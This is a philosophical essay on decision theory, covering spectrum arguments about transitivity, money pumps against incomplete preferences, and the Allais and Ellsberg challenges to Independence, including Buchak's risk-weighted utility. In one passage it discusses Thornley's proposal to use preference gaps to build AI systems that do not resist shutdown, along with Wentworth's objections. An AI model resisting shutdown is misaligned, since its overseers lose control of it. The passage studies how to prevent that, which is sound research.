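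In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) explains how transitivity could fail. On what he calls the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. Each outcome then has a place on a scale of goodness, as each person has a height, so betterness has to be transitive. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter can depend on what we compare the outcome with. For example, duration may decide which of two almost equally intense pains is worse, but it may hardly matter when we compare agony with an itch.

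### Which judgement should go?

Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve claim that the general argument is invalid because of a difficulty resembling Zeno's paradox. A series of pains can keep getting milder without ever becoming mild. For example, intensities of 100, 95, 92.5, 91.25 and so on never fall below 90. A slightly milder but longer pain can then always be worse without any finite sequence linking agony to an itch. Equal steps, as in the table, avoid this problem but require the stronger premise that more time can always make up for a drop of one full point.

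Someone who wants to keep Transitivity could deny this premise at some point in the sequence. Perhaps no amount of pain at intensity 36 is as bad as a certain amount at intensity 37. This is logically consistent, but it is hard to believe that such a small difference in intensity could matter so much. Timid theories have the same difficulty with slight changes in probability.

Vagueness might make this easier to accept. There is no exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap, and perhaps there is no exact level of pain at which duration stops mattering. It could then be false that every pain is worse than the one before, even though we can't point to a step that fails. Defenders of spectrum arguments reply that they compare each pair of pains directly and find a clear difference, so they aren't relying on a vague word like "heap".

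Another possibility is that some neighbouring pains are incommensurable, so that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Toby Handfield and Wlodek Rabinowicz have argued that vagueness and incommensurability can both block the argument, but only in an extreme form. Ordinarily, if we can't rank two jobs, a large enough pay rise for one would make it better. To block the argument, the milder pain must never become clearly worse than its neighbour, however long it lasts. If it did become clearly worse at some duration, we could choose that duration and the sequence would continue.

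Or we could accept that the itch is worse. Nobody can imagine 1.7 × 10²⁷ years, which is more than 10¹⁷ times the age of the universe. When people try, they probably imagine a long, tedious itch, and a day of agony is worse than that. This seems a good reason to distrust the last comparison, but most of the others also involve absurd lengths of time. Pain 51 already lasts trillions of years, so someone who distrusts her judgements about large numbers can't be very confident about the steps after it either. Even so, it would be odd to give up Transitivity because of judgements like these.

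John Broome thinks Transitivity is part of what "better than" means. "Heavier than" and "taller than" are transitive, and so, on his view, is any comparative formed from an adjective. If he is right, anyone who ranks the pains in a circle is misusing "better than". Temkin denies that the meaning of "better than" makes Transitivity true. Even if Broome is right, his point doesn't settle which of the judgements about pain to give up.

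*The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel 2018) gives an argument that depends less on what "better" means. Nebel constructs spectra that combine good and bad experiences. Opponents of Transitivity who accept the judgements about these spectra must say that something good is worse than something that isn't good. Nebel thinks this is impossible, so he rejects the spectrum arguments. Even someone who accepts circles of betterness may balk at saying that something good is worse than something that isn't, which gives his argument an advantage over simply insisting on Transitivity.

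We may also be able to decide what to do without settling whether betterness is transitive. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues that the question of which option in a whole spectrum is best has several answers, none of which depends on whether betterness is transitive. It concludes that spectrum cases challenge transitivity less than they seem to.

### Can a money pump settle what is better?

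Suppose someone accepts all the judgements about pain, and her preferences follow them. She is about to have the day of agony, and a trader offers to leave her alone for a dollar. If she refuses, he will offer to swap the agony for pain 2, and if she refuses that, for pain 3, and so on up to pain 100, the itch. At the last offer she would take the itch. She prefers pain 99 to the itch, so she would take pain 99 at the offer before, and by the same reasoning she would take pain 2 when it was offered. But she prefers a day of agony and the loss of a dollar to pain 2, so she pays the dollar and keeps the agony. She could have had the itch, which she prefers to the agony, by refusing every offer but the last.

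This result is embarrassing, but it concerns her preferences. To draw a conclusion about betterness, we also have to assume that a rational person who knows one thing is better than another will prefer it. If betterness were circular, such a person would have circular preferences, and the money pump is supposed to show that rational people don't. But a follower of Rachels and Temkin could reject the assumption. Perhaps it is sometimes rational not to prefer what is better, because a person who always did so would be too easy to exploit. Rachels thinks that giving up Transitivity would make little practical difference, since exceptions are rare and it could still serve as a rule of thumb.

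Some alleged circles may not allow a money pump. Many people think a large population of very happy people gets better if we add many extra people whose lives are barely worth living. They also think that a population with higher total well-being, in which everyone's life is barely worth living, would be better still, but worse than the original. Gustafsson considers the view that each of us could have come into existence only through the exact causal history that produced us. On this view, the same extra people could not exist at the ends of different branches of a decision tree, so nobody could offer the trades. He rejects it because it seems no more plausible than the claim that each of us could die only in the way we actually will.

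The more serious problem is that the pump's premises are not neutral. On the Essentially Comparative View, the alternatives to an outcome can affect which of its features matter. Someone who holds this view has a reason to say that an option she has passed up can still matter, which Decision-Tree Separability denies. She can also say that a day of agony is a different outcome when an itch was available, which Gustafsson's rule allows only if it is rational to care about that difference. Someone who believes that an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features will find these premises natural, but she already has a reason to accept Transitivity.

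## Money pumps against incomplete preferences

Preferences can be incomplete without being circular. A woman with two job offers, one at a school in Leeds and one on a research ship, might prefer neither. If an extra dollar from the school doesn't help her decide, she isn't indifferent between them either, so she violates Completeness. Aumann called Completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory, in a passage quoted in Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). Gustafsson's money pumps against circular preferences don't rely on Completeness, but his full arguments for Transitivity and for the standard form of Independence do.

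### Having to choose

A common defence of Completeness is that she has to take one of the jobs, and her choice will reveal what she prefers. But one choice can't distinguish a preference from an arbitrary pick, or indifference from a gap in her preferences. Suppose that, offered the choice many times, she sometimes picks the school and sometimes the ship, and is just as erratic when the school pays a dollar more. Yet she always takes the school job with the extra dollar over the same job without it. If she were indifferent between the original jobs, the extra dollar would lead her to pick the school every time, so her choices reveal a gap.

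Preferential gaps can also arise when the stakes are high. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, imagine someone who can save either her mother from a flood or her father from an avalanche. She then remembers that the government offers free grief counselling, but only to the families of flood victims, so she would get it if she saved her father. She would rather have the counselling than not, but it doesn't make her prefer to save him. This doesn't seem irrational.

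Bales and colleagues also argue that someone with a finite mind can't keep infinitely many preferences consistent. Gustafsson's comparison with a calculator shows that she needn't store them all. But a calculator's answers are consistent because it follows the rules of arithmetic, and it isn't obvious that she has a similar procedure for comparing jobs and parents.

### A pump that only permits a loss

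Suppose she holds the school job. A recruiter offers to swap it for the ship job, and if she accepts, he will offer to swap the ship job for the school job less a dollar. She has no preference between the options in either swap, so she may accept both and end up with her original job and a dollar less. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump.

She doesn't have to lose the dollar, because she may keep the ship job. The recruiter would then have only exchanged one job for another, so this is a poor way to exploit her. But if she accepts both swaps, she has knowingly paid for something she could have kept for free, and Gustafsson thinks at least one of her choices must have been irrational. It can't have been giving up the ship job, since she didn't prefer it to what she got, and the original school job was no longer available. So the mistake was giving up the school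 job. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she does later, so giving up the school job was a mistake even if she would have kept the ship job.

This leads him to a principle of precaution, on which an agent shouldn't pass up an option to face a later choice that might leave her with a soured version of it, unless the later choice also includes something she prefers.

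### The Precaution Money Pump

A cautious agent keeps the school job and escapes the Single-Souring pump, but Gustafsson has another pump that exploits her caution. The recruiter now makes up to four offers, which she knows in advance, and the sequence ends if she accepts one. She has no preference between the ship job and the school job, and neither a dollar off the ship job nor two dollars off the school job would give her a preference.

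| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: pay $1 to keep the school job | School less $1 | School less $2, or ship | Accept |
| Second: pay $2 to keep the school job | School less $2 | Ship | Either |
| Third: swap for the ship job | Ship | School, or ship less $1 | Accept |
| Fourth: swap for the ship job less $1 | Ship less $1 | School | Either |

She reasons backward from the fourth offer, where she might choose either job. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the ship job less a dollar, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the ship job, so precaution requires her to accept it. That means she might end up with either the school job less $2 or the ship job at the second offer. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her in the school job and $2 poorer, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to paying $1, so she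 accepts it and pays the recruiter a dollar for a job she already had.

Unlike the Single-Souring pump, this one is forcing, provided that we accept the principle of precaution. Gustafsson derives that principle from Decision-Tree Separability and three further premises:

- Accepting both swaps in the Single-Souring pump, or in any case like it, is irrational.
- If an agent's credences and preferences are rational but a sequence of her choices isn't, at least one of the choices is irrational.
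- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact do later.

He also assumes that if a gap survives a small loss on one side, it survives some small loss on the other. His reason is that if she is too perplexed to compare two things, the perplexity should affect both equally.

Gustafsson's argument here needs more assumptions than his argument against circular preferences, as he and Tomi Francis acknowledge in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025). Oddly, the pump also fails against someone who never looks ahead, because she would compare the school job with the same job less a dollar and keep her dollar.

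### Remembering what one turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests that an agent with preference gaps can protect herself by never choosing an option she likes strictly less than one she has already turned down. If she gives up the school job for the ship job, she won't then accept the school job less a dollar. In the Precaution pump she can safely refuse the first offer. Once she has refused to pay $1 for the school job, she won't pay $2 for it, and if she refuses the ship job, she won't later take it less a dollar. She ends up with one of the two jobs and pays nothing.

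Thornley proves that the policy never makes her choose against her preferences, assuming that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows the whole decision tree and that she can use backward induction. Suppose she can take A now or move on to a choice between B and C. If she preferred A to both, she would foresee ending up with something worse and take A. So if she moves on, at least one of B and C isn't worse than A.

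Now suppose the policy forces her to act against a strict preference. It forbids B because she prefers A to B, and leaves her with C although she prefers B to C. By Transitivity, she prefers A to C, so both B and C are worse than A, which contradicts what we have just shown. The proof extends to larger trees because anything she prefers to a permitted option is also permitted.

Petersen proves more general results in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under Petersen's rule, the agent considers the plans that are still available and acceptable to her, and follows any that wasn't worse than another such plan at an earlier point. In any finite decision tree that she knows, this rule keeps her from accepting a sure loss or missing a sure gain, and it never makes her choose against a preference. The proofs require only that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one, which is weaker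 than Transitivity. They cover agents who replan at every step and agents who use backward induction.

In Petersen's version of backward induction, when the agent foresees a choice between options she doesn't rank, she works out the rest of the problem once for each way of making that choice, then picks the solution she likes best. In Gustafsson's version, the cautious agent instead treats that choice as something that might go badly.

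### Is the policy rational?

The obvious objection is that the policy makes her choices depend on options she has already passed up. At the fourth offer, she has no preference between the school job and the ship job less a dollar. The policy forbids taking the ship job less a dollar only because she turned down a better version of it earlier, and under Decision-Tree Separability that shouldn't affect her choice.

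Gustafsson's book predates Thornley's policy but discusses a similar one, the Conservative Approach, on which a person sticks to her plan as long as she doesn't prefer to depart from it. He classes this as a form of resolute choice. He accepts that it would block the Precaution pump if rationality required following it, and that, unlike some other forms, it never requires her to choose against her preferences. But he can't see what would be irrational about departing from the plan. Her only reason to rule out the ship job less a dollar was that she could have had the job at full salary, which is no longer available by the fourth offer.

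This may well show that she is allowed to depart from the plan. But she is also allowed to stick to it, and she keeps her dollar if she does. Gustafsson's argument implies that she should pay the dollar to avoid the later choices even if she is certain that she would stick to the plan. It is hard to accept that rationality requires her to pay to prevent a mistake she knows she won't make. And if we want to predict what people, firms or machines will do, it doesn't matter whether the policy is rationally required, as long as they can follow it.

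### Gaps in name only?

Another worry is that an agent who protects herself in this way will end up acting as if her preferences were complete, which Petersen calls trammelling. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who write about AI alignment, argue that agents with gaps in their preferences do worse than they could unless they fill the gaps. Suppose the woman moves only when someone offers her a job she prefers. The recruiter offers the ship job and, if she accepted, would then offer to swap it for the school job plus a dollar. She refuses the ship job, so she never gets the extra dollar. She would have done better by committing in advance to accept both swaps, and with enough such commitments she would act as if her preferences were complete.

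Thornley replies that if she knows about the offers, she can simply plan to accept both. If she can't look ahead, filling the gap may not help. Suppose she picks the school job with probability p and the ship job otherwise. There is an even chance that picking the ship would have led to the school job plus a dollar, and an even chance that picking the school would have led to the ship job plus a dollar. The probability that she misses the better version of the job she picked is

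½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is. Committing her to one of the jobs would help only if one of these situations were more likely than the other. If the first had a probability of 0.6, always picking the ship would reduce her chance of missing out to 0.4.

Wentworth answers that in examples like this the agent is merely indifferent between keeping the gap in her preferences and filling it. He suspects this is because small decision trees leave out most possible trades, and he expects such examples to matter much less in a larger world with more opportunities to trade. Thornley concedes that an agent with gaps may have no reason to preserve them. This matters to him because he wants to use gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

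Wentworth also objects that under Petersen's rule, an agent who has picked a plan acts as though she preferred it. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. Wentworth thinks a system's behavior after it has picked is what matters for shutdown. Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans at the start doesn't make a system safe to shut down, and says that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions.

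Petersen also considers an agent who discovers new branches of the tree as she goes. If the branches contain no new options, her choice between her original options stays as open as before. If they do, she stays free to choose between at least one option from each class, where she can compare options within a class but not across classes. Ordinary gaps don't divide options this way. A large enough raise would make the school job better than the ship job, so she can compare the better-paid school job with both the ship job and the original school job. But she can't compare those two with each other, so the second guarantee doesn't cover her.

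### More than one utility function

No single utility function can represent preferences with gaps, but a set of functions can. The agent finds one lottery at least as good as another if and only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility:

p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in the set.

Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, credits Aumann with this approach to lotteries, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok with developing it. Suppose the woman's preferences fit two functions, one that gives more weight to security and one that gives more weight to adventure:

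| | u₁ (security) | u₂ (adventure) |
|---|---|---|
| School | 10 | 4 |
| Ship | 5 | 8 |
| Museum | 7 | 5 |

She has a gap between the school and the ship because the two functions rank them differently. A dollar that adds only a thousandth to both of an option's numbers doesn't change this. A raise that adds 5 to both of the school's numbers makes them 15 and 9, and she then prefers the school. These preferences satisfy Transitivity and Independence because the ranking from each function does.

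### Gambles between jobs she can't compare

The museum job shows a strange consequence of this theory. A coin toss between the school and the ship has expected utilities of 7.5 and 6, so she prefers the toss to the museum, even though she prefers neither the school nor the ship to the museum. Lederman objects that she will end up with one of those two jobs, not with the toss itself. Lederman's axiom of Negative Dominance says that if someone prefers one lottery to another, she must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Hardly anyone would deny this when preferences are complete.

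Lederman shows that Negative Dominance can conflict with Independence when preferences are incomplete. Suppose someone always wants more apples and more oranges, but has no preference about trades that gain one fruit and lose the other. In gambles that involve only one kind of fruit, she cares only about the average outcome.

A 50/50 gamble between (2, 0) and (−2, 0) is then as good as no change, and so is one between (0, 2) and (0, −2). By Independence, a lottery that gives all four outcomes an equal chance is also as good as no change. We improve two of the outcomes by replacing (−2, 0) with (−2, 2) and (0, −2) with (2, −2). By Independence, the new lottery is better than no change.

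Two of the gamble's outcomes, (2, 0) and (2, −2), differ only in oranges, so an even gamble between them is as good as (2, −1). Likewise, an even gamble between (0, 2) and (−2, 2) is as good as (−1, 2). Independence then implies that a coin toss between (2, −1) and (−1, 2) is better than no change. But she doesn't prefer either of these trades to no change, so she violates Negative Dominance. Lederman shows that the conflict remains when large enough gains can make up for losses, and develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up Independence.

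Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance. In their example, one compensation package offers $160,000 and 35 days of vacation, and the other is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values both money and vacation linearly would presumably prefer the sure package, even if she doesn't prefer it to either result of the toss. They think Negative Dominance requires her to care about how outcomes rank overall, as if this mattered apart from the money and the vacation.

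They also discuss a choice between two gambles on a coin toss. One gives the woman the school job on heads and the ship job on tails. The other gives her the ship job plus a dollar on heads and the school job plus a dollar on tails. She has no preference between the two results however the coin lands. Bales and colleagues hold that an option is permissible if it is no worse than the alternatives in any state, so she may choose the gamble without the extra dollar. But the other gamble gives her the same chance of each job and an extra dollar, so she should prefer it by stochastic dominance.

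A defender of Bales and colleagues could say that the agent knows she would have no preference if she saw how the coin had landed, so she may as well have none now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that this kind of reasoning fails in simpler cases. Suppose one ticket pays a dollar on heads and another a dollar on tails. The agent knows she won't be indifferent between them after the toss, but she should be indifferent now.

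Their own argument for preferring the extra dollar relies on Transitivity, the Sure-Thing Principle (a relative of Independence), and the claim that only chances matter in choices without gaps. Lederman's theory also respects stochastic dominance, so someone could take the extra dollar and keep Negative Dominance, but she would then have to reject Independence, even if nobody could exploit her gaps.

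## Sequential-choice arguments for the independence axiom

Someone can have a preference between any two options, with no circles among them, and still violate Independence. The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known example in 1953. In modern versions there are four lotteries, and a ticket drawn from a hundred decides what each of them pays:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
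|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Lottery 2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| Lottery 3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2, because they don't want to risk a sure million. They also prefer lottery 4 to lottery 3, because a 10% chance is nearly as good as an 11% chance and the prize is much larger.

No utility function fits both preferences. Let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, m and 1. Preferring lottery 1 to lottery 2 requires m > 0.10 + 0.89m, so 0.11m > 0.10. But preferring lottery 4 to lottery 3 requires 0.11m < 0.10.

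Lotteries 1 and 2 pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do lotteries 3 and 4. By Independence, a column that is the same for both options shouldn't affect the preference between them. But when that column changes from $1 million to nothing, many people's preferences reverse.

Daniel Ellsberg's urn works the same way. It contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 if a randomly drawn ball is red to one that pays $100 if it is black, but prefer a $100 bet on black or yellow to a $100 bet on red or yellow. Within each pair, both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow. The first preference requires a credence in black below 1/3, and the second requires one above 1/3.

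### Paying to avoid an offer

*Money-Pump Arguments* contains a scheme for exploiting people who prefer A to B but prefer a mixture of B and C to the same mixture of A and C. An example is the person described earlier, who prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million.

Suppose she holds a ticket that depends on the roll of a die. If it lands on 1 to 4, she gets a coin toss for $3 million, and if it lands on 5 or 6, she gets nothing, so her chance of $3 million is one in three. An exploiter tells her that he will make up to two offers.

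| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the roll: pay $1 to hear no more offers | One-in-three chance of $3M, less $1 | Two-in-three chance of $1M, because she would accept the later offer | Accept |
| After a roll of 1 to 4: swap the coin toss for $1M | $1M | Coin toss for $3M | Accept |

She knows that she would take the million after a good roll, so refusing to pay gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She likes that chance less than her ticket, so she pays the dollar. If she had refused both offers, she would have kept the ticket without paying, which means she is a dollar worse off however the die and the coin land.

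The argument doesn't depend on the exploiter being generous, because if she did accept the later offer, he would give up $1 million for a gamble worth $1.5 million on average.

*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) gives an argument that needs no exploiter. The die is rolled, and if it lands on 1 to 4, she chooses between the million and the coin toss. Before the roll, she prefers the plan of choosing the toss, but once the die has landed on 1 to 4, she prefers the million. Whichever plan she follows, at some point she prefers another plan that is available to her.

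### The same chances for less money

The pump doesn't work on everyone who shows the Allais pattern. The first eleven tickets give either a sure $1 million or a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and someone might be indifferent between these when nothing else is at stake. She then has no preference between A and B that the exploiter could use.

Gustafsson adapts an argument by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa to cover her. Suppose a fair coin decides which of her less preferred lotteries she gets, with heads giving her lottery 3 and tails lottery 2. After the toss, an exploiter will offer to charge her $2 to swap lottery 3 for lottery 4, or lottery 2 for lottery 1, and she would accept in either case. Before the toss, he offers to leave her alone if she pays him $1.

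If she makes no trades, she has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. If she waits and swaps, she has the same chances but ends up $2 poorer, so she pays the dollar.

The scheme also works with the urn. Suppose she wins on "red or yellow" if the coin lands heads, and on black if it lands tails. Her chance of winning is 1/2 whatever the proportion of black balls. The swaps would cost her $2 and give her "black or yellow" on heads and red on tails, which also wins with chance 1/2.

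Unlike the argument with the die, this argument needs the premise that if two gambles have the same chances, and every outcome of one is better than the corresponding outcome of the other, a person should prefer the one with the better outcomes. Caution is no reason to reject this premise, since the worse gamble is no safer.

### How much Independence this gives

Both pumps exploit agents whose preferences reverse, but the axiom in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires an agent who prefers A to B to prefer the A-mixture to the B-mixture as well. The pump with the die shows only that she mustn't prefer the B-mixture. She might be indifferent between the mixtures, or have a preferential gap.

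Gustafsson shows that the difference matters by inventing a theory that allows such indifference. Outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling. The value of a lottery is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that is negative. A good outcome is better than a neutral one, but a half-and-half mixture of either with a cancelling outcome is worth zero. The theory satisfies Completeness, Transitivity, Continuity and the weaker requirement, but it isn't expected utility theory. Though the theory is implausible, it proves that the weaker requirement can't replace the axiom.

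To get the full axiom, Gustafsson adds three assumptions. Completeness rules out the gap between the mixtures. Transitivity and a form of stochastic dominance, by which making one possible outcome of a lottery worse makes the lottery worse, cover the case where the agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between the mixtures. She should still prefer A to B if A costs some small amount, say a dollar. By dominance, the A-mixture is better than the same mixture with A less a dollar, so by Transitivity the B-mixture is better than that too. She therefore prefers "A less a dollar" to B, but prefers the B-mixture to the mixture with "A less a dollar", and the exploiter can use his pump.

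The full argument is therefore only as strong as the argument for Completeness. In 2020 Gustafsson thought that arguments of this kind couldn't establish Completeness. The Precaution Money Pump, which uses extra premises, is his later attempt to establish it. Someone who finds that argument unconvincing can accept that violations of Independence like Allais's are irrational without accepting the axiom.

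### Hammond and the shape of the tree

The economist Peter Hammond had already used the tree with the die in 1988, in an argument that doesn't mention exploitation. Levi reports that Hammond expected much of the controversy about the axioms to disappear once people saw what follows from valuing acts by their consequences. Hammond thought it followed that, if two trees offer the same consequences, "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to what a person ends up with (quoted in the philosopher Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, 1990).

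In one tree, she chooses before the roll between a one-in-three chance of $3 million and a two-in-three chance of $1 million. In the other, the die is rolled first, and if it lands on 1 to 4 she chooses between the coin toss and the million. Her two plans in the second tree give the same lotteries as the two options in the first, so on Hammond's principle she should end up with the same lottery in both. The choice after the roll is also a tree, and she should choose there as she would if it were the whole problem. If she prefers the million to the toss, she must then prefer the two-in-three chance of $1 million to the one-in-three chance of $3 million, as Independence requires.

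In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) restates the argument in terms of regret. He shows that a set of pairwise comparisons can guide a person through every finite decision tree, without leading her to a result she could have foreseen regretting, if and only if the comparisons satisfy Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and a version of Savage's P2. Continuity has to be added separately.

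Regret here means judging one's own choice to be a mistake, not being disappointed by bad luck. Hammond takes his model from Savage, who had shown the Allais pattern himself and decided that it was a mistake. Savage compared his mistake to that of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who pays $93.85 more to have a radio included, because the difference seems trifling, although he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for a car he already owned.

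Completeness holds by definition here, because Hammond defines preference by which of two options is regrettable and counts a person as indifferent if neither is. The woman with two job offers would then violate Transitivity instead, because the ship job still wouldn't be regrettable if the school offered an extra dollar.

Hammond also has to exclude branches with a probability of zero. Two plans that differ only on such a branch give the same lottery, so if one is acceptable, the other is too. Both choices on the branch would then be acceptable, whatever they are, so no choice would ever be unacceptable.

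A person who shows the Allais pattern may not feel, as the car buyer does, that she has made a mistake. The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed calling behaviour irrational for a person only if she would want to change it after having it explained to her. By this standard, a person who has followed the proof and still prefers lotteries 1 and 4 is not irrational. Hammond answers that regret about consequences matters, not regret about axioms. But she regrets the consequences only if she agrees that the two trees should lead to the same result, and Hammond's principle comes very close to assuming Independence. Gustafsson's pump at least gives her a reason to care, because she loses a dollar.

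### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

The main rival to expected utility theory in this debate comes from Lara Buchak, who argued in 2013 that the Allais pattern is rational. On her view, a person's attitude to risk depends on both their utilities and a risk function r, which determines how much a chance of doing better counts.

Suppose we order a lottery's outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Let P₂ be the chance of getting at least the second-worst outcome, P₃ the chance of getting at least the third-worst, and so on. The lottery's risk-weighted expected utility is

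REU = u₁ + r(P₂)·(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)·(u₃ − u₂) + …

She starts with the value of the worst outcome, since she is sure to get at least that much, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting it. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she is cautious, and an improvement with an even chance counts for only a quarter of its size.

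With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1 million and $5 million, the Allais lotteries come out as follows:

| | Chance of at least $1M | Chance of $5M | REU | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lottery 2 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| Lottery 3 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| Lottery 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | 0.20 |

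She prefers lottery 1 to lottery 2 and lottery 4 to lottery 3, as many people do. Someone with the same utilities who maximized expected utility would choose lotteries 2 and 4. The theory doesn't explain the Ellsberg pattern by itself, because when every bet has the same two prizes, she prefers the bet she thinks she is more likely to win.

Her preferences satisfy Completeness and Transitivity, and Gustafsson notes that Buchak also accepts stochastic dominance. So she differs from an expected utility maximizer only in violating Independence.

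She can be exploited, though. With these numbers, a 10/11 chance of $5 million is worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 to her, so she prefers it to a sure million. Suppose she has a sure million, and an exploiter says he will draw one of a hundred tickets and offer to swap her million for that chance if the ticket is one of the first eleven. She would accept, so waiting for the draw amounts to having lottery 2, which is worth 0.9901. If her utility is linear in money up to $1 million, she will pay up to $9,900 to stop him from making the offer, which leaves her with the million she already had minus the payment.

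### Three ways to respond

Buchak's agent can look ahead and pay, as in the table of offers. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice. Its defenders can say, as in the professor's case, that paying is sensible because she would abandon a plan to refuse both offers. Gustafsson can agree, because he is criticizing her preferences, not her choice. She could still reply that a dollar in a contrived case is a reasonable price for being cautious in all the others. The argument against her then depends mainly on the "no rational luck" premise, which makes one possible case enough to show that her preferences are irrational.

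The economist Mark Machina rejected separability in 1989. On his view, a risk that a person has run remains relevant after it fails to materialize, just as what she ate for lunch remains relevant to what she wants for dinner. After a roll of 4, she is choosing between a million and a coin toss, having already run a one-in-three risk of getting nothing. Given that risk, she prefers the toss, as she did before the roll, so she refuses both offers and loses nothing.

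Machina's critics can answer that lunch matters at dinner because the diner is still full or tired of fish. If a risk she ran earlier still affects her, for example through relief or trembling hands, we can include that effect in the description of the outcome. If it doesn't, it is hard to see what difference the risk makes to her now. Machina also cited a mother with one treat to give, who wants to abide by the coin toss that decided which child gets it, but Gustafsson counts her concern for fairness as part of the outcome.

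McClennen's answer is resolute choice. The agent decides before the roll to keep the toss, and keeps it afterwards because that was her plan. Machina's agent behaves the same way in this case, but McClennen's explanation depends on the agent having made a plan.

### Six ways to be resolute

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice is plausible only until someone explains how it works, and he identifies six accounts of it. Suppose the agent has planned to refuse both offers, the die has landed on 4, and the exploiter offers the million.

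| Account | What she does, and why |
|---|---|
| Counter-Preferential | She prefers the million but refuses it |
| Revision | Making the plan changed her preferences, so she now prefers the toss |
| Constraint | Making the plan left her unable to accept |
| Second-Order | A higher-order preference for being steadfast overrides her preference for the million |
| Fine-Grained | She prefers "the toss, as planned" to "the million, by breaking my plan" |
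| Conservative | She sticks to the plan unless she prefers to depart from it, so she takes the million |

The Conservative account can block the Precaution pump but doesn't help her here, because she strictly prefers the million.

Gustafsson objects to the Counter-Preferential account on the grounds that it is irrational to choose what one disprefers, all things considered. The agent might answer that the plan serves her ends, since following it is better than what she would have had without it. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason before the roll, but her alternative now is a sure million, which she prefers to the toss.

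A defender of resolute choice can ask why the agent's preferences after the roll should take precedence over her earlier ones. Before the roll, she would rather be someone who keeps such plans, and people who keep them never pay the dollar. *On Money-Pump Arguments* makes a related objection on behalf of "updateless" agents, who choose the policy that looks best at the start and carry it out without reconsidering. Decision-Tree Separability is false for them, and Gustafsson's whole series of arguments depends on it. This seems the best reply available to her. It shows that calling her irrational requires a premise about which moment's preferences count, and that losing a dollar doesn't establish that premise. It doesn't show that refusing the million is rational.

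Gustafsson objects to the Revision account that if the agent can escape exploitation only by changing her preferences, something was wrong with the old ones, and "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." But her attitude to risk survives the change. If someone offers her the same million tomorrow, with no die roll beforehand, she will take it, whereas an expected utility maximizer would choose the same way on both days.

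Gustafsson's other objection to this account also applies to the Constraint account. If the agent can change her preferences or bind herself in advance, as Ulysses did, that is an extra option and belongs in the decision tree. The exploiter can then attach a cost to it, or choose a case in which she doesn't have it. Even if she can usually bind herself for free, by signing a contract or making a promise, this protects her only in practice, because Gustafsson needs just one possible case in which she can't.

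The Second-Order account reduces to the Fine-Grained one, because the axioms apply to the agent's overall preferences, which should already include a wish to be steadfast. Gustafsson then asks why she should care about the plan for its own sake. Her reasons for making it no longer apply after the roll, and having once decided to do something is not a reason to do it. A wish not to be exploited doesn't help either. If it led her to refuse the first offer, she could no longer be exploited, so the wish would have no further effect and she would take the million. She can foresee this at the first offer, before she has lost anything, so she should already regard the ticket as lost.

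Many people care about sticking to their decisions, and this is not obviously irrational. As with past options, Gustafsson needs to explain why a past decision can't matter if the mother's past coin toss can.

### Risks already run

In the money pumps for Transitivity and Completeness, Decision-Tree Separability requires the agent to ignore options she has given up. In those for Independence, it also requires her to ignore a risk she has run. Gustafsson's comparison with sunk costs is more persuasive for the options than for the risk, because the options are gone whatever she does next.

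The risk of rolling a 5 or 6 is also gone after the roll, but she couldn't change it before the roll either. Both plans carried the same one-in-three chance of nothing, and she still let it affect her choice between them, because the sure million lost its special appeal once that risk was added. If it was reasonable before the roll to count a risk she couldn't change, she can ask why she must stop counting it afterward.

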